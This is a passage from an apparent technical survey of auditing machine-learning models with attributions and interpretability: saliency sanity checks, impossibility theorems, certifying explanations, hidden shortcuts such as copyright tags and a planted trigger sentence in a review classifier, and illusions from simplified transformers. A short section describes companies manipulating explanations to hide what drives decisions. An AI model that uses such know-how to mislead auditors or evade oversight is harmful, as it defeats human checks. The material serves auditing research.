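Other researchers disputed what failing the test means. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that an image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. A trained network and a random one may both respond to it, so a faithful method could produce similar maps for both. They designed tasks in which the correct map for a trained network would differ from a random network's. In one, each image showed two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both objects for an untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one, so it passed the test it had failed on ordinary images.

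Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, compared the parameter test with another measure of faithfulness. They blurred parts of an image and checked whether the output changed most where the heat map had high scores. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did much better on this measure than plain or integrated gradients, but worse on the parameter test. Several of the researchers had helped to develop layer-wise relevance propagation, so they had an interest in the result, but they gave mathematical reasons why the two tests ranked the methods differently.

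The parameter test counts a low similarity between the maps from before and after randomisation as success. Two maps of random noise have almost no similarity, so a method that ignored the model and drew random dots would score extremely well. The test can also penalise a faithful map, because randomising the later layers leaves the earlier ones intact. If the early layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should show the lake as irrelevant both before and after. Intact early layers do not explain why guided backpropagation's maps stayed the same when the whole network was random, though Yona and Greenfeld's point about the choice of images might.

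A failed test should warn an auditor, but how serious the warning is depends on the task. A pass is weak evidence because it shows only that the map changes with the model. Yona and Greenfeld similarly concluded that, once the tasks are well chosen, the test may be so easy to pass that it can't separate good methods from bad ones.

### Equal scores for models that behave differently

An attribution can depend on the model, follow its formula exactly, and still mislead someone who uses it to predict what the model will do. Consider two models with a single input:

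f(x) = x and g(x) = 4x − 3x²

Suppose an auditor explains the outputs of f and g at x = 1 using integrated gradients with a baseline of 0. The slope of f is 1 everywhere, so its score is 1. The slope of g is 4 − 6x, which falls from 4 at the baseline to −2 at x = 1. Its average over this range is 1, so g also gets a score of 1. The two models also give the same output at x = 1.

If the auditor takes the positive score to mean that a higher x gives a higher output, that is right for f but wrong for g, which is falling at x = 1. At x = 1.2, f gives 1.2 and g gives 0.48. Switching to SHAP with the same baseline would not help, because with only one feature, completeness requires the score to equal the model's output at x = 1 minus its output at x = 0, which is 1 for both models.

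A score of zero can mislead in the same way. The function x − x² is 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1, so its score is 0, even though the function is falling at x = 1. In a study of cancer trials, Ruishan Liu and colleagues (2021) took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on their measure of patient survival.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, use that study to illustrate a general result. They imagine a user who wants to know which of two behaviours a model has near an input x, such as whether its output rises or falls as feature j increases. The user sees only the attribution and must decide. Let the specificity be the probability that the user correctly recognises the first behaviour, and the sensitivity the probability that the user correctly recognises the second. Both refer to the worst case among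 all the models with that behaviour. The theorem is that, for any complete and linear attribution method and any way of reading the scores,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A user who flips a coin gets 50% for both and so achieves equality. The attribution therefore does not guarantee that the user will do better than chance.

Besides completeness and linearity, the theorem requires that the feature can vary continuously around x and that the baseline puts some probability outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near x with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, which neural networks of moderate size can do.

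The proof relies on the fact that a model's behaviour near x does not determine its outputs elsewhere. Suppose a one-feature model outputs 10 at x and its output is decreasing there. By completeness, the feature's score is 10 minus the model's average output on the baseline. If that average is 7, the score is 3, and if it is 13, the score is −3. A model whose output is increasing at x can produce the same two scores, so any score can occur with either behaviour. Linearity extends the argument to inputs with many features, because if the output depends only on feature j, the score of j is the same as in the one-feature model.

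The theorem concerns the worst case, which ordinary training may rarely produce, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For the simple models ax^n − x, with the coefficient a drawn from a normal distribution, they proved that for a range of baselines, the sign of a complete and linear attribution disagrees with the sign of the true slope at x = 1 in 25% to 50% of cases.

They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 test inputs per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction. They used the attributions to predict whether raising the feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and LIME, a method that fits a simple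 linear model to the outputs near an input, sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did on images. The image experiments treated each pixel as a feature, whereas an auditor usually looks at whole regions of a heat map, but the theorem also extends to groups of features.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not imply that every attribution is wrong. The heat maps for the older horse classifier highlighted the copyright tag, and editing the pictures confirmed that the tag changed the output.

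Reliable inference is also possible in some cases. The common attribution methods recover a linear model's behaviour exactly, and the gradient correctly describes how a model responds to very small changes around x. The gradient can fail over a wider neighbourhood. For example, the slope of g at x = 1 is −2, which shows that g is falling there but not that it rises until x = 2/3.

A user can also skip the attribution and query the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse a test that changes a feature at random within the chosen range and reports a dependence if the output changes. It never raises a false alarm, and its chance of detecting a real dependence after n queries is

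sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))^n

where δ is the size of the range, ε is the smallest change in output that matters, and L is a limit on how fast the output can change. For a range of 5%, an output change of 1%, and L = 1, five queries give a sensitivity of 92%.

The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may have to change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, the same requirements take about 20,000 queries. At that rate, 20 features would take about 200 million. Direct queries therefore work best when the auditor already has a specific suspicion to test, though an attribution can still help the auditor find one.

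An audit result for one model may also not apply to another. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) claims that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them by importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The argument assumes that many models fit the data equally well, like the 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. A computer has checked the proof, but the proof rests on 16 axioms, and the check cannot show that they describe real models. If the claim is right, a developer who retrains a model on the same data may need a new audit, even if the test score has not changed.

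### Explanations from an interested party

The problems described so far arise even when everyone is honest, but explanations can also be made misleading on purpose. A company that uses a model to screen job applicants, for example, has an interest in explanations that make its decisions look fair, and it controls both the model and the software that explains it. Ghorbani and colleagues (2019) and Dombrowski and colleagues (2019) showed that people can manipulate common explanation tools to get the results they want. The company can build a model, or an explainer, that displays acceptable reasons while the decisions depend on something else.

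*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies whether an outsider could detect explanations that misdescribe the model. The auditor receives a random sample of cases, with the model's decision and the provider's explanation for each, but cannot query the model on other inputs. A group of rejected applicants comparing their letters would be in roughly this position.

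Each explanation consists of a region R_x around the case x and a simple rule g_x that is supposed to match the model inside the region. Suppose an applicant is told that the company rejects everyone with no degree and less than three years' experience. The region contains all such people, and the rule is "reject". If the auditor finds someone in the region whom the company accepted, the explanation is not entirely accurate. The local loss measures how often this happens:

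L(x) = probability that g_x(x′) ≠ f(x′), for a random case x′ in R_x

To measure how common bad explanations are, the auditor chooses a threshold γ and estimates the share of cases whose local loss is at least γ. If γ is 10%, a result of 5% means that one applicant in 20 received an explanation that is wrong for at least a tenth of the people it covers.

To check an explanation, the auditor needs other cases from the same region. Let λ be the probability that a random case falls in the smallest region that the explainer uses. If λ is one in a million, a sample of a million cases contains one from that region on average, and the auditor needs several. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that the required sample grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ. With fewer cases, for any method the auditor might use, there is a model and an explainer for which the estimate is wrong at least a third of the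 time. They also gave a method that succeeds with a sample of about

1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

cases, ignoring logarithmic factors, where ε₁ and ε₂ are the errors that the auditor will tolerate in the threshold and in the estimated share.

The lower bound shows that, in the worst case, an auditor cannot succeed by combining weak evidence from many small regions. Its proof constructs models for which a handful of cases from a region give no information about whether that region's explanation is good. This worst case is more relevant when the provider has a reason to choose such a model.

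When data have many dimensions, a local explanation may be accurate only in a very small region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider cases that lie on three spheres, one inside another, where the model puts the middle sphere in one class and the other two in another. The explainer uses a linear rule to describe the model inside a ball around a point on the outer sphere. In a large ball, the spheres curve too much for a flat boundary to separate the classes, and a small ball contains very few cases. They prove that either the rule is wrong for at least a sixth of the cases in the ball, or the ball contains at most 3^(1−d) of all cases, where d is the number of dimensions. That is about one case in 20,000 for d = 10 and about 6 in 10^48 for d = 100, where no realistic sample would contain a second case from the ball.

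Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect explanations for images, which have thousands of dimensions, to be just as local. They infer this from published heat maps, which seem specific to one picture, but they did not measure the regions the explanations cover. For tables with few columns, an explanation can cover a region large enough to audit. Their analysis excludes SHAP because it isn't clear what region or rule a set of Shapley values describes.

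Even a successful audit of this kind would show only that the stated rules match the decisions. A provider could give each applicant a rule that is accurate but leaves out the reason that matters. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that outsiders who see only decisions and explanations cannot verify the explanations in complex settings, and that a third-party auditor needs more access, perhaps to the model's parameters or its training data.

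### Certifying the region where an explanation holds

An auditor who can choose the model's inputs does not have to wait for random cases to fall in a small region. Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, use this kind of access to find out how far an explanation extends. They start with an explanation e of the model f at one input, in a form that also gives predictions for other inputs, such as a weighted sum of the features. They measure how well the two agree at any input x by the fidelity,

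fidelity(x) = 1 − |f(x) − e(x)|,

and look for the largest box around the original input in which the fidelity never falls below a threshold, such as 0.75.

The procedure tries a box of a certain width and queries the model at up to Q points inside it. If the fidelity is high enough at every point, it tries a larger box, and if not, a smaller one. The simplest version picks the points at random. A more elaborate version queries mostly around the points with the lowest fidelity so far, which helps most when there are thousands of features.

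The guarantee is probabilistic. If the explanation fails in a fraction q of the box, the probability that Q random queries all miss the failures is (1 − q)^Q. With 1,000 queries, this is less than 0.005% if q is 1%, 37% if q is 0.1%, and 90% if q is 0.01%. The auditor does not know q in advance, so Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate the strength of the guarantee from the fidelities they observe.

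One test of the procedure used an artificial model for which the right answer was known. Near the chosen input, the model rises with a slope of 1 in every feature, while the explanation gives a slope of 0.75. These errors add up across features, so with d features the largest valid box extends only 1/d in each direction. With 10 features, that distance is 0.1. The adaptive version reported 0.142 on average when given 10 queries, so it certified boxes in which the explanation sometimes failed. With 10,000 queries, it reported 0.1. With 10,000 features, the correct distance is 0.0001, so the explanation covers almost none of the space even though each of its slopes is only a quarter too low.

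On real data, LIME's explanations usually held in much larger boxes than SHAP's, but they sometimes matched the model less well at the input they were meant to explain. For one application in a credit dataset, LIME's fidelity at that input was below 0.75, so there was no box to certify. In the same dataset, explanations of other applications inside a certified box shared 85% of their five most important features with the certified explanation, compared with 77% for random applications outside it.

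This partly solves the faithfulness problem, provided that the auditor can query the same model that the provider deploys. The certificate covers how closely the explanation agrees with the model, to within the chosen tolerance. At a fidelity of 0.75, the model could give a probability of 0.6 where the explanation gives 0.4, which would lead to opposite decisions if the cut-off were 0.5. The certificate also doesn't depend on whether the model is correct, so a box still passes if the model is wrong throughout it and the explanation describes the model accurately.

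The size and shape of the box limit how useful the certificate is under distribution shift. Fog changes nearly every pixel of a photograph, so a foggy version of an audited picture is likely to lie far outside a small box around the original. Inside the box, random queries estimate the fraction of the volume where the explanation fails, but the data in use may be concentrated in one corner. If the explanation fails in only 0.1% of the box, 1,000 queries have a good chance of missing the failure, yet that 0.1% could contain most of the inputs the model receives after a shift.

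## What if the audited data never show the flaw?

A model can contain a shortcut even when its explanation is faithful and an auditor is right to approve it, because the cue that triggers the shortcut may be missing from the audit set. *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks* (Linhardt, Müller and Montavon, 2023) describes an auditor who obtains an image classifier from a third party. The developers trained it on photographs of horses with a copyright tag in the corner, like those that misled the older horse classifier. The auditor can't see the training data and has only a small set of untagged pictures. On these pictures the model is accurate, and its heat maps highlight the horses. In use, it classifies a cat as a horse because the picture has a tag.

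A better attribution method would not reveal the problem. Linhardt and colleagues show that in layer-wise relevance propagation, integrated gradients and some similar methods, the relevance that unit i receives from unit j in the next layer has the form

R_ij = a_i · ρ(w_ij) · d_j

Here a_i is the activation of unit i, or how strongly it responds to the input, and w_ij is the weight of its connection to unit j. The function ρ increases with the weight and is zero at zero, and d_j depends mainly on the rest of the network. If unit i responds only to copyright tags, a_i is zero on every picture without a tag, so its relevance is zero. That score is correct, because the unit contributes nothing to the output for those pictures. The audit argument fails at persistence because the model follows a sound rule on every audited input and a different rule when a tag appears.

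Scores for named concepts have the same limitation. Adebayo and colleagues compared flawed and normal models on their scores for concepts other than the planted cue. Their statistical tests did not distinguish the two kinds of model, whether the cue was a tag, stripes or blur. They advise auditors who want to confirm a suspected shortcut to compute heat maps for inputs that contain the cue, and for the class it predicts. An auditor can follow this advice only if they already suspect a particular cue and have inputs that contain it.

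### How many explanations are enough?

If the cue does occur in the data from which the auditor draws, we can calculate the risk of missing it. Let s be the share of images in a class that carry the cue. The probability that n randomly chosen images from that class include none with the cue is

(1 − s)^n

ISIC 2019, a public collection of skin-lesion photographs, provides a realistic value for s. About 1.5% of its training images of melanocytic nevi, or common moles, contain a coloured patch that has nothing to do with the diagnosis. An auditor who inspects explanations for 50 random images from this class has a 47% chance of seeing no patch at all. The chance falls to about 5% with 200 images and below 1% with 305. An auditor who doesn't know which of the collection's eight diagnoses has the problem needs about 200 images from each, or 1,600 in total, for the same 5% chance of missing it.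 If only 0.1% of the images in the affected class contained a patch, an auditor who inspected 700 of them would still miss it about half the time.

These figures assume that the auditor notices the patch whenever it appears in an explanation. If the auditor notices it only 30% of the time, independently for each explanation, the chance of missing it in all 200 explanations is (1 − 0.3 × 0.015)^200, or 41%.

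The relevant share, s, is the share in the data the auditor draws from, which may differ from the share in the training data or in use. If the auditor's hospital never photographs moles with coloured patches, s is zero and the chance of missing the patch is 100% for every n. The same happens if someone removes the images with patches while cleaning the data before the audit.

However many clean explanations auditors see, they can't tell from these alone whether the model has no shortcuts or the audit set lacks the cue that would reveal one. If an auditor drew 700 mole images at random from the ISIC training data, the chance of finding no patch would be about one in 40,000. If a set of that size has no patches, they were almost certainly excluded systematically, but an auditor could conclude this only by already knowing that the training data contain patches.

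### Models that pass a clean audit

Linhardt and colleagues reproduced systematic exclusion with three image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), ISIC 2019, and ImageNet (everyday photographs). They added the artefact to MNIST themselves, while the other two collections already contained artefacts.

| Task | Artefact | Share of the affected class in training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST: recognise ten digits | Three pixels in the corner of 8s | 70% |
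| ISIC: recognise eight diagnoses | Coloured patch beside moles | 1.5% |
| ImageNet: tell cartons from crates, envelopes or packets | Watermark and web address on cartons | 43.8% |
| ImageNet: tell mountain bikes from tandems | Grey frame around mountain bikes | 2.8% |

For ImageNet, the researchers used two standard networks that anyone can download, rather than training flawed models themselves. These networks had learnt the shortcuts from the original photographs.

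The audit set in each task contained 700 images per class, with images repeated where a class had too few. None had the artefact, and the model classified all of them correctly. Linhardt and colleagues assumed that the auditor approved the explanation for every image, so the experiments show what can happen after a clean audit but don't measure how well people carry out audits.

The researchers then measured accuracy on new images twice, once without the artefact and once with it on every image. The images were otherwise identical, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the artefact, except where it covered part of the object. On MNIST, the original model lost about 30% of its clean accuracy when every digit had the three pixels. Accuracy also fell in the other tasks, and nothing in the audit sets had indicated these drops.

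A test with the artefact on every image is extreme but not the worst case, because some of the images are 8s, for which the three pixels still point to the right answer. A shift that put the pixels on every digit except 8 could cause more errors.

### Damping what the audit did not exercise

Linhardt and colleagues propose a remedy that does not require finding the shortcut. Their method, Explanation-Guided Exposure Minimization (EGEM), keeps the parts of the network that were active on the approved images and weakens the rest. For the connection from unit i to unit j, let w_old be the original weight and w the new one. In the simplest case, where ρ(w) = w, the method chooses the w that minimises

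E[(a_i w d_j − a_i w_old d_j)²] + λ · E[(w d_j)²]

where E is the average over the audit set. The first term is the change in the explanation, so it penalises departures from what the auditor approved. The second term measures how strongly the connection would pass on a signal if unit i became active. It does not contain a_i, so it also penalises connections from units that stayed silent throughout the audit. The number λ sets the balance between the two terms.

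If a_i and d_j are statistically independent, both terms contain the factor E[d_j²]. Dividing by it leaves

E[a_i²] · (w − w_old)² + λw²

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to w is zero, which gives E[a_i²] · (w − w_old) + λw = 0. Solving for w:

w = c_i · w_old, with c_i = E[a_i²] / (E[a_i²] + λ)

All the connections that leave unit i shrink by the same factor, so multiplying the unit's activation by c_i has the same effect. With λ = 0.1, a unit with E[a_i²] = 1.9 keeps 1.9/2.0, or 95%, of its signal. A unit with E[a_i²] = 0.1 keeps half, and a unit that was inactive on the audit set keeps none.

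The final rule contains no relevance scores. The explanations matter only because the auditor uses them to decide which images count towards the average.

The rule works best when separate units detect the shortcut and the valid features, but often the same units detect both. Suppose that horses activate two units equally, while a tag raises the first unit's activation and lowers the second's by the same amount. Both units are active on untagged pictures of horses, so the rule keeps both, and the tag still has its effect. Linhardt and colleagues therefore developed a second version, PCA-EGEM, which uses principal component analysis to find the combinations of units that vary most over the audit set. In the example, the sum of the two activations varies from one horse picture to another, but the difference between them stays at zero. PCA-EGEM keeps the sum and removes the difference, which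 carries the effect of the tag.

The researchers replaced the three pixels on the 8s with other cues. EGEM lost accuracy when the cue was a blur, a change of colour, or a missing lower half of the digit, but the second version, PCA-EGEM, remained accurate with all of them.

### How well the remedy works

The researchers compared their methods with simpler ones, such as training the whole network further on the clean audit set or refitting only its last layer. On MNIST, every method brought accuracy to within 4% of the original model's clean accuracy, with or without the three pixels.

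On the skin lesion images, no method completely removed the effect of the coloured patch. PCA-EGEM did best, raising accuracy on images with patches by more than 10 percentage points without losing accuracy on clean ones. Further training on clean images improved clean accuracy but hardly changed accuracy on images with patches. Clean images never activate the shortcut, so training on them does little to remove it.

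PCA-EGEM was also the most robust method for cartons, except against envelopes, where further training did better. For mountain bikes, no method improved on the original model when every picture had a grey frame. Linhardt and colleagues suggest that the frame's effect was so small that removing it did not make up for the accuracy lost through the remedy. Each ImageNet task had only about 100 test photographs, plus mirrored copies, so small differences between methods mean little.

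The remedy also worked on text. The researchers trained a language model to classify film reviews as positive or negative, after adding the sentence "But that's just my unrefined opinion" to a quarter of the positive training reviews. The model was right for 92.4% of ordinary test reviews but only 50%, no better than guessing, when every review ended with the sentence. After they applied PCA-EGEM, accuracy was 90.1% on ordinary reviews and 88.8% with the sentence. The shortcut depended on the fragment "fine", which the model produces when it splits up the word "unrefined". When the researchers left that fragment out, the shortcut did not develop. An auditor reading ordinary reviews would have little reason to suspect the shortcut.

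### The price of damping, and how much to apply

Damping also removes valid features that are rare in the audit set. Suppose a unit detects an unusual but medically important sign, and has an activation of 2 on one image in 700 and 0 on the rest. Its E[a_i²] is 4/700, or about 0.006, so with λ = 0.1 it keeps only 5% of its signal and is damped nearly the same as a unit that detects copyright tags.

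Linhardt and colleagues tested PCA-EGEM on a model that detects blond hair in portraits of celebrities, and it improved detection in some groups but worsened it in others. Their audit set contained 400 correctly classified portraits whose heat maps highlighted the area around the hair. The original model had also learnt to treat shirt collars as evidence against blond hair. PCA-EGEM weakened this effect although nobody had pointed it out, and the model then detected more of the blond men and more of the blond people wearing neckties. But it detected fewer of the blond people who wore hats or appeared in blurry pictures. The hair is hard to see in those pictures, and the original model had probably relied on weaker cues such as make-up.

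To choose λ well, the auditor would need to know how much each value reduces the shortcut's effect, and measuring that requires images that contain the artefact. With only clean images, the auditor can measure just how much clean accuracy each value loses. An auditor who chose λ by clean accuracy alone would tend to pick a very small value and leave the shortcut in place.

Linhardt and colleagues instead set a limit on the loss of clean accuracy and apply the strongest damping that stays within it. They used a limit of 5% in their main experiments and recommend between 1% and 5%. These are rules of thumb from tasks in which the researchers knew the artefact and could check the result, and the best limit varied between tasks. On MNIST, PCA-EGEM lost about 4% of its accuracy under the 5% limit, although a limit of zero would have removed the shortcut without any loss of accuracy. The loss is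 usually larger when the audit set is small, because more of the valid features never appear in it.

The auditor's model is therefore probably less exposed to hidden shortcuts, but the auditor has no measured limit on its error when one appears. Linhardt and colleagues suggest running the original and the damped model side by side in use. If their outputs differ on an input, that input may have activated something the audit did not cover, and a person can review it.

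### Creating the missing inputs

Many methods for repairing a model work only if someone already knows the flaw. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026), for example, presents a way to remove an artefact from the training images and train a new model on the cleaned data. The method selects what to remove by measuring how much each component of the images overlaps with the region containing the artefact, so someone must already have found that region.

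An auditor who doesn't know the flaw can try to generate images that the audit set lacks. The generator that Bender and colleagues use to expose shortcuts can also help remove them. They add its edited images to the training data, labeled according to whether a judge decides the relevant feature has changed, then retrain the model and repeat.

They split the images into four groups, with and without the shortcut cue in each of two classes, and averaged the accuracies of the four groups. The table compares the original model, the model after retraining, and the best of five other repair methods.

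| Task | Original | After retraining with generated images | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square | 51.1% | 94.5% | 78.6% |
| Smiling faces, with a copyright tag as the cue | 51.3% | 79.6% | 68.7% |
| Blond hair, with sex as the cue | 72.7% | 79.1% | 77.5% |
| Cancer in tissue slides, with the hospital as the cue | 55.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% |
| Rat ovarian follicles, with size as the cue | 65.9% | 83.9% | 79.8% |

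The other methods had an advantage, because Bender and colleagues told them which images contained the cue.

Generated images can reveal flaws that heat maps miss, as they did in the follicle task. Biologists distinguish growing follicles from dormant ones by the layers of cells around the egg, but growing follicles are also usually larger, and the model had learnt to use size. A heat map that highlighted the follicle would have looked reasonable. In the generated images, changing the follicle's size while keeping the cells the same changed the model's answer. After retraining, the generator had to alter the cells to change the answer.

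The method also worked in two of the tasks when the cue and the class always occurred together in the training data. No existing image could then show the shortcut failing, so the generator had to create the missing combinations. But the data still contained the cue. The auditor of a third-party model may have no pictures with tags, and a generator trained only on untagged pictures is unlikely to draw one.

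The quality of the generator matters even when the data contain the cue. Bender and colleagues tried three older generators on the task with the small square, and two left accuracy at 51.1%. On the tissue slides, none of the three helped, and two made the model worse.

The judge must also be reliable. A judge that accepted and rejected edits at random left the model no more accurate than chance. In most of the experiments, the judge was a second model trained on data without the shortcut. The researchers tried a human judge on only one task, the small square. This also improved the model, but that task is much easier to judge than a tissue slide.

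### Searching the model itself

A shortcut has to be stored somewhere in the network, so an auditor might find it without any input that triggers it. In *DORA*, Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022) present a search that needs no data. For each unit in a layer, the search starts from an image of random noise and repeatedly adjusts it to increase the unit's activation. The resulting images show what the unit responds to most strongly.

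One unit in a version of CLIP, the general-purpose image model, shows why synthetic images can help. The synthetic image for this unit revealed that it responds to *Star Wars*. ImageNet has no *Star Wars* pictures, so an auditor who saw only the ImageNet photographs that activate the unit most strongly would misread what it detects, however many photographs they had.

A layer can contain thousands of units, so Bykov and colleagues also look for unusual ones automatically. They show each unit's synthetic images to every unit in the layer and record the average responses as a list of numbers, r_i for unit i. The distance between units i and j is

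d(i, j) = √((1 − cos(r_i, r_j)) / 2)

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. The distance is 0 if the lists point in the same direction and about 0.71 if they are at right angles. A unit that is far from most of the others is an outlier, and the auditor inspects it by eye.

The search relies on flaws looking out of place among the concepts a model needs for its task. This is plausible for a watermark in a model that recognises animals, but less so for the size of a follicle, which is a natural property of the object. Some of the outliers that Bykov and colleagues found were legitimate concepts that only one unit had learnt.

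The method also assumes that a unit's strongest responses explain what it does. Bykov and colleagues acknowledge that this ignores weaker responses and that a single unit can detect several different things. They also note that synthetic images are usually harder to understand than photographs. Even a clear picture of a watermark shows only that the model can detect watermarks. The auditor then knows what to test, but still has to add a watermark to some ordinary pictures to find out whether the model's output depends on it.

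More recently, researchers have tried to interpret the connections between concepts as well as the concepts themselves. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, train a second network to reproduce the computations of an image model using a small number of active features at a time, many of which people can interpret. The second network's weights give each connection from one feature to another a strength that is the same for every input. Chen and colleagues use these connections to look for shortcuts automatically, and claim to be the first to do so without knowledge of the subject.

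The search still depends on data. Chen and colleagues used ImageNet to choose the settings of the second network, and they found that raw connection strengths can be large between features that rarely occur together. They therefore multiply each strength by the probability that both features are active on the same image:

ŵ = P(s and t are both active) · w

This correction made the results more accurate on familiar images. When the researchers disabled the ten features that ŵ ranked as most important for a class, CLIP's accuracy fell from 60% to 22%. It fell only to 48% when they chose the features by w alone. But if no image in the sample has a copyright tag, a feature that detects only tags is never active, so its connection to "horse" gets a weight of zero.

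## Does a mechanism found on familiar data predict behaviour on new data?

An accurate account of how a model handles familiar inputs helps certify it for new ones only if the account still holds when the inputs change (the premise of persistence). Heat maps are hard to test this way because each one describes a single decision. Researchers who study a model's mechanisms, the internal computations that produce its behaviour, can make more general claims and test them on inputs they didn't use to find those mechanisms.

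Most of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer reads its input as a sequence of tokens, such as words or brackets, and represents each one by a list of numbers. Its attention heads move information between positions. Each head computes a query q and a key k for every position, and position n then gives an earlier position i the weight

a(n, i) = exp(q_n · k_i) / Σ_m exp(q_n · k_m)

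where the sum covers position n and everything before it. The weights add up to 1, and the head passes to position n an average of the information at those positions, weighted accordingly. Since people can read the weights directly, they are a common starting point for working out what a model computes.

### Simplified copies that match until the data change

Even a small transformer contains too many numbers to read, so researchers usually simplify a model before interpreting it. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) tests whether simplified models behave like the originals on new data.

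The models were two-layer transformers with one head per layer, trained on strings of nested brackets. The strings used 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep, and the models had to predict the closing brackets. A closing bracket must match the most recent bracket that is still open, so after `([]{` the only valid closing bracket is `}`. The models made no errors on strings whose pattern of opening and closing had occurred in training and almost none on new patterns. On strings nested more deeply than those in training, they were right about 75% of the time.

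The first layer seemed to work out how deeply each bracket was nested, and the second seemed to use this depth to attend to the most recent open bracket. To simplify the second layer, Friedman and colleagues collected its queries and keys for 1,000 training strings and applied singular value decomposition, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. They kept only the first few directions and ran the model with the reduced queries and keys.

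With four dimensions, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time on familiar patterns. On new patterns their predictions differed considerably, because the simplified model was often wrong where the original was still right. An auditor who judged the original by its simplified copy would have underestimated the original's accuracy on new patterns.

A simplified version with eight dimensions failed in some cases at depths 11 and 12, where the original succeeded. Friedman and colleagues' analysis suggests that the simplified vectors keep coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, and lose finer distinctions. Knowing only whether a depth is odd or even is enough to tell depth 3 from depth 4, but not from depth 5. The coarse information may be enough for the model to handle simple strings.

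Another simplification led to the opposite mistake. Friedman and colleagues made a copy of the model that gave all its attention to the position with the highest weight. The copy matched the original on every test except the one with deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. In that test, the original sometimes gave the right bracket the highest weight but also gave too much weight to others. An auditor who relied on the copy would have overestimated the original's accuracy on deeper nesting.

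The researchers found similar gaps in four-layer models trained to predict the next character in Java code. When they simplified one head at a time, the resulting models agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, though not less often on Java code with deeper nesting. The gap was largest for words that had already appeared in the same function. Simplifying one head, which seemed to copy earlier words, reduced agreement on these words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages.

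The method of simplification partly explains these gaps. Singular value decomposition keeps whatever varies most in the sample. A feature that matters mainly for unusual inputs varies little in a sample of ordinary ones, so the method discards it, much as damping removes a unit that was silent on the audit set. Adding unusual inputs to the sample could help if the auditor has them, but the model may still represent an important feature only weakly. Friedman and colleagues compare this to early research on the retina, which used simple bars and grids as stimuli. These could not have revealed what some retinal neurons do, because those neurons respond only when an object moves differently from its background.

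All these models were small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. They suggest that simplifying several connected components together could cause larger differences.

### Two rules that agree on every training example

In Friedman and colleagues' experiments, the original model usually performed better on new data than its simplified copy did. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) studied a case in which familiar data could not determine the right prediction. They trained transformers to classify strings of round brackets as true or false, on examples that fitted two different rules.

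Let o(j) be the number of opening brackets among the first j symbols of a string, and c(j) the number of closing ones. For a string of length n, the counting rule is

o(n) = c(n)

and the nesting rule adds the condition that

o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j from 1 to n.

The string `(()())` satisfies both rules and `((()` satisfies neither. The rules disagree on `())(()`, which satisfies the counting rule because it has three brackets of each kind, but breaks the nesting rule because its third symbol closes a bracket that was never opened. Li and colleagues left all such strings out of the training data. Half of the training strings satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither, so a model could get a perfect score on them with either rule. The new data consisted of 1,000 strings on which the rules disagree, and they counted "false", the answer under the nesting rule, as correct.

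They trained 270 models with one, two or three layers and two or four heads per layer. They also varied the weight decay (a setting that pushes parameters towards zero during training), the random starting values and the order of the examples. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On new strings, 66 models always followed the counting rule and only three always followed the nesting rule. Many of the others came close to following one of the two rules. Changing only the starting values or the order of the examples sometimes changed accuracy on the new strings by more than 90 percentage points.

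Eighteen models followed neither rule on the new strings, answering "true" if a string began with an opening bracket and "false" if it began with a closing one. They can't have used this rule on familiar strings, because it gives the wrong answer for half of those that should be classified as "false". Persistence therefore failed, and an auditor who had correctly worked out how these models classified familiar strings would have been wrong about the new ones. All 18 had one layer and no weight decay. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training, and that the models had learnt to suppress it on familiar strings but not on others.

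### Predicting the rule from attention patterns

Li and colleagues then tried to predict each model's behaviour on the new strings from its attention on familiar ones. They recorded how much weight each head gave to each bracket from the marker that ends the string, where the model gives its answer. They call a position a violation if, up to and including that position, the string has more closing brackets than opening ones. In `())(()`, only the third bracket is a violation. A head tracks violations on a string if it gives every violation more weight than every other bracket, or every violation less. If a head did this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both violations and other positions, the researchers predicted that its model would follow the nesting rule.

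The prediction worked well for the 180 models with two or three layers. Of the models with such a head, 96% labelled more than half of the new strings according to the nesting rule. Of all the models that labelled most of the new strings this way, 68% had such a head. No one-layer model had such a head, and none learnt the nesting rule.

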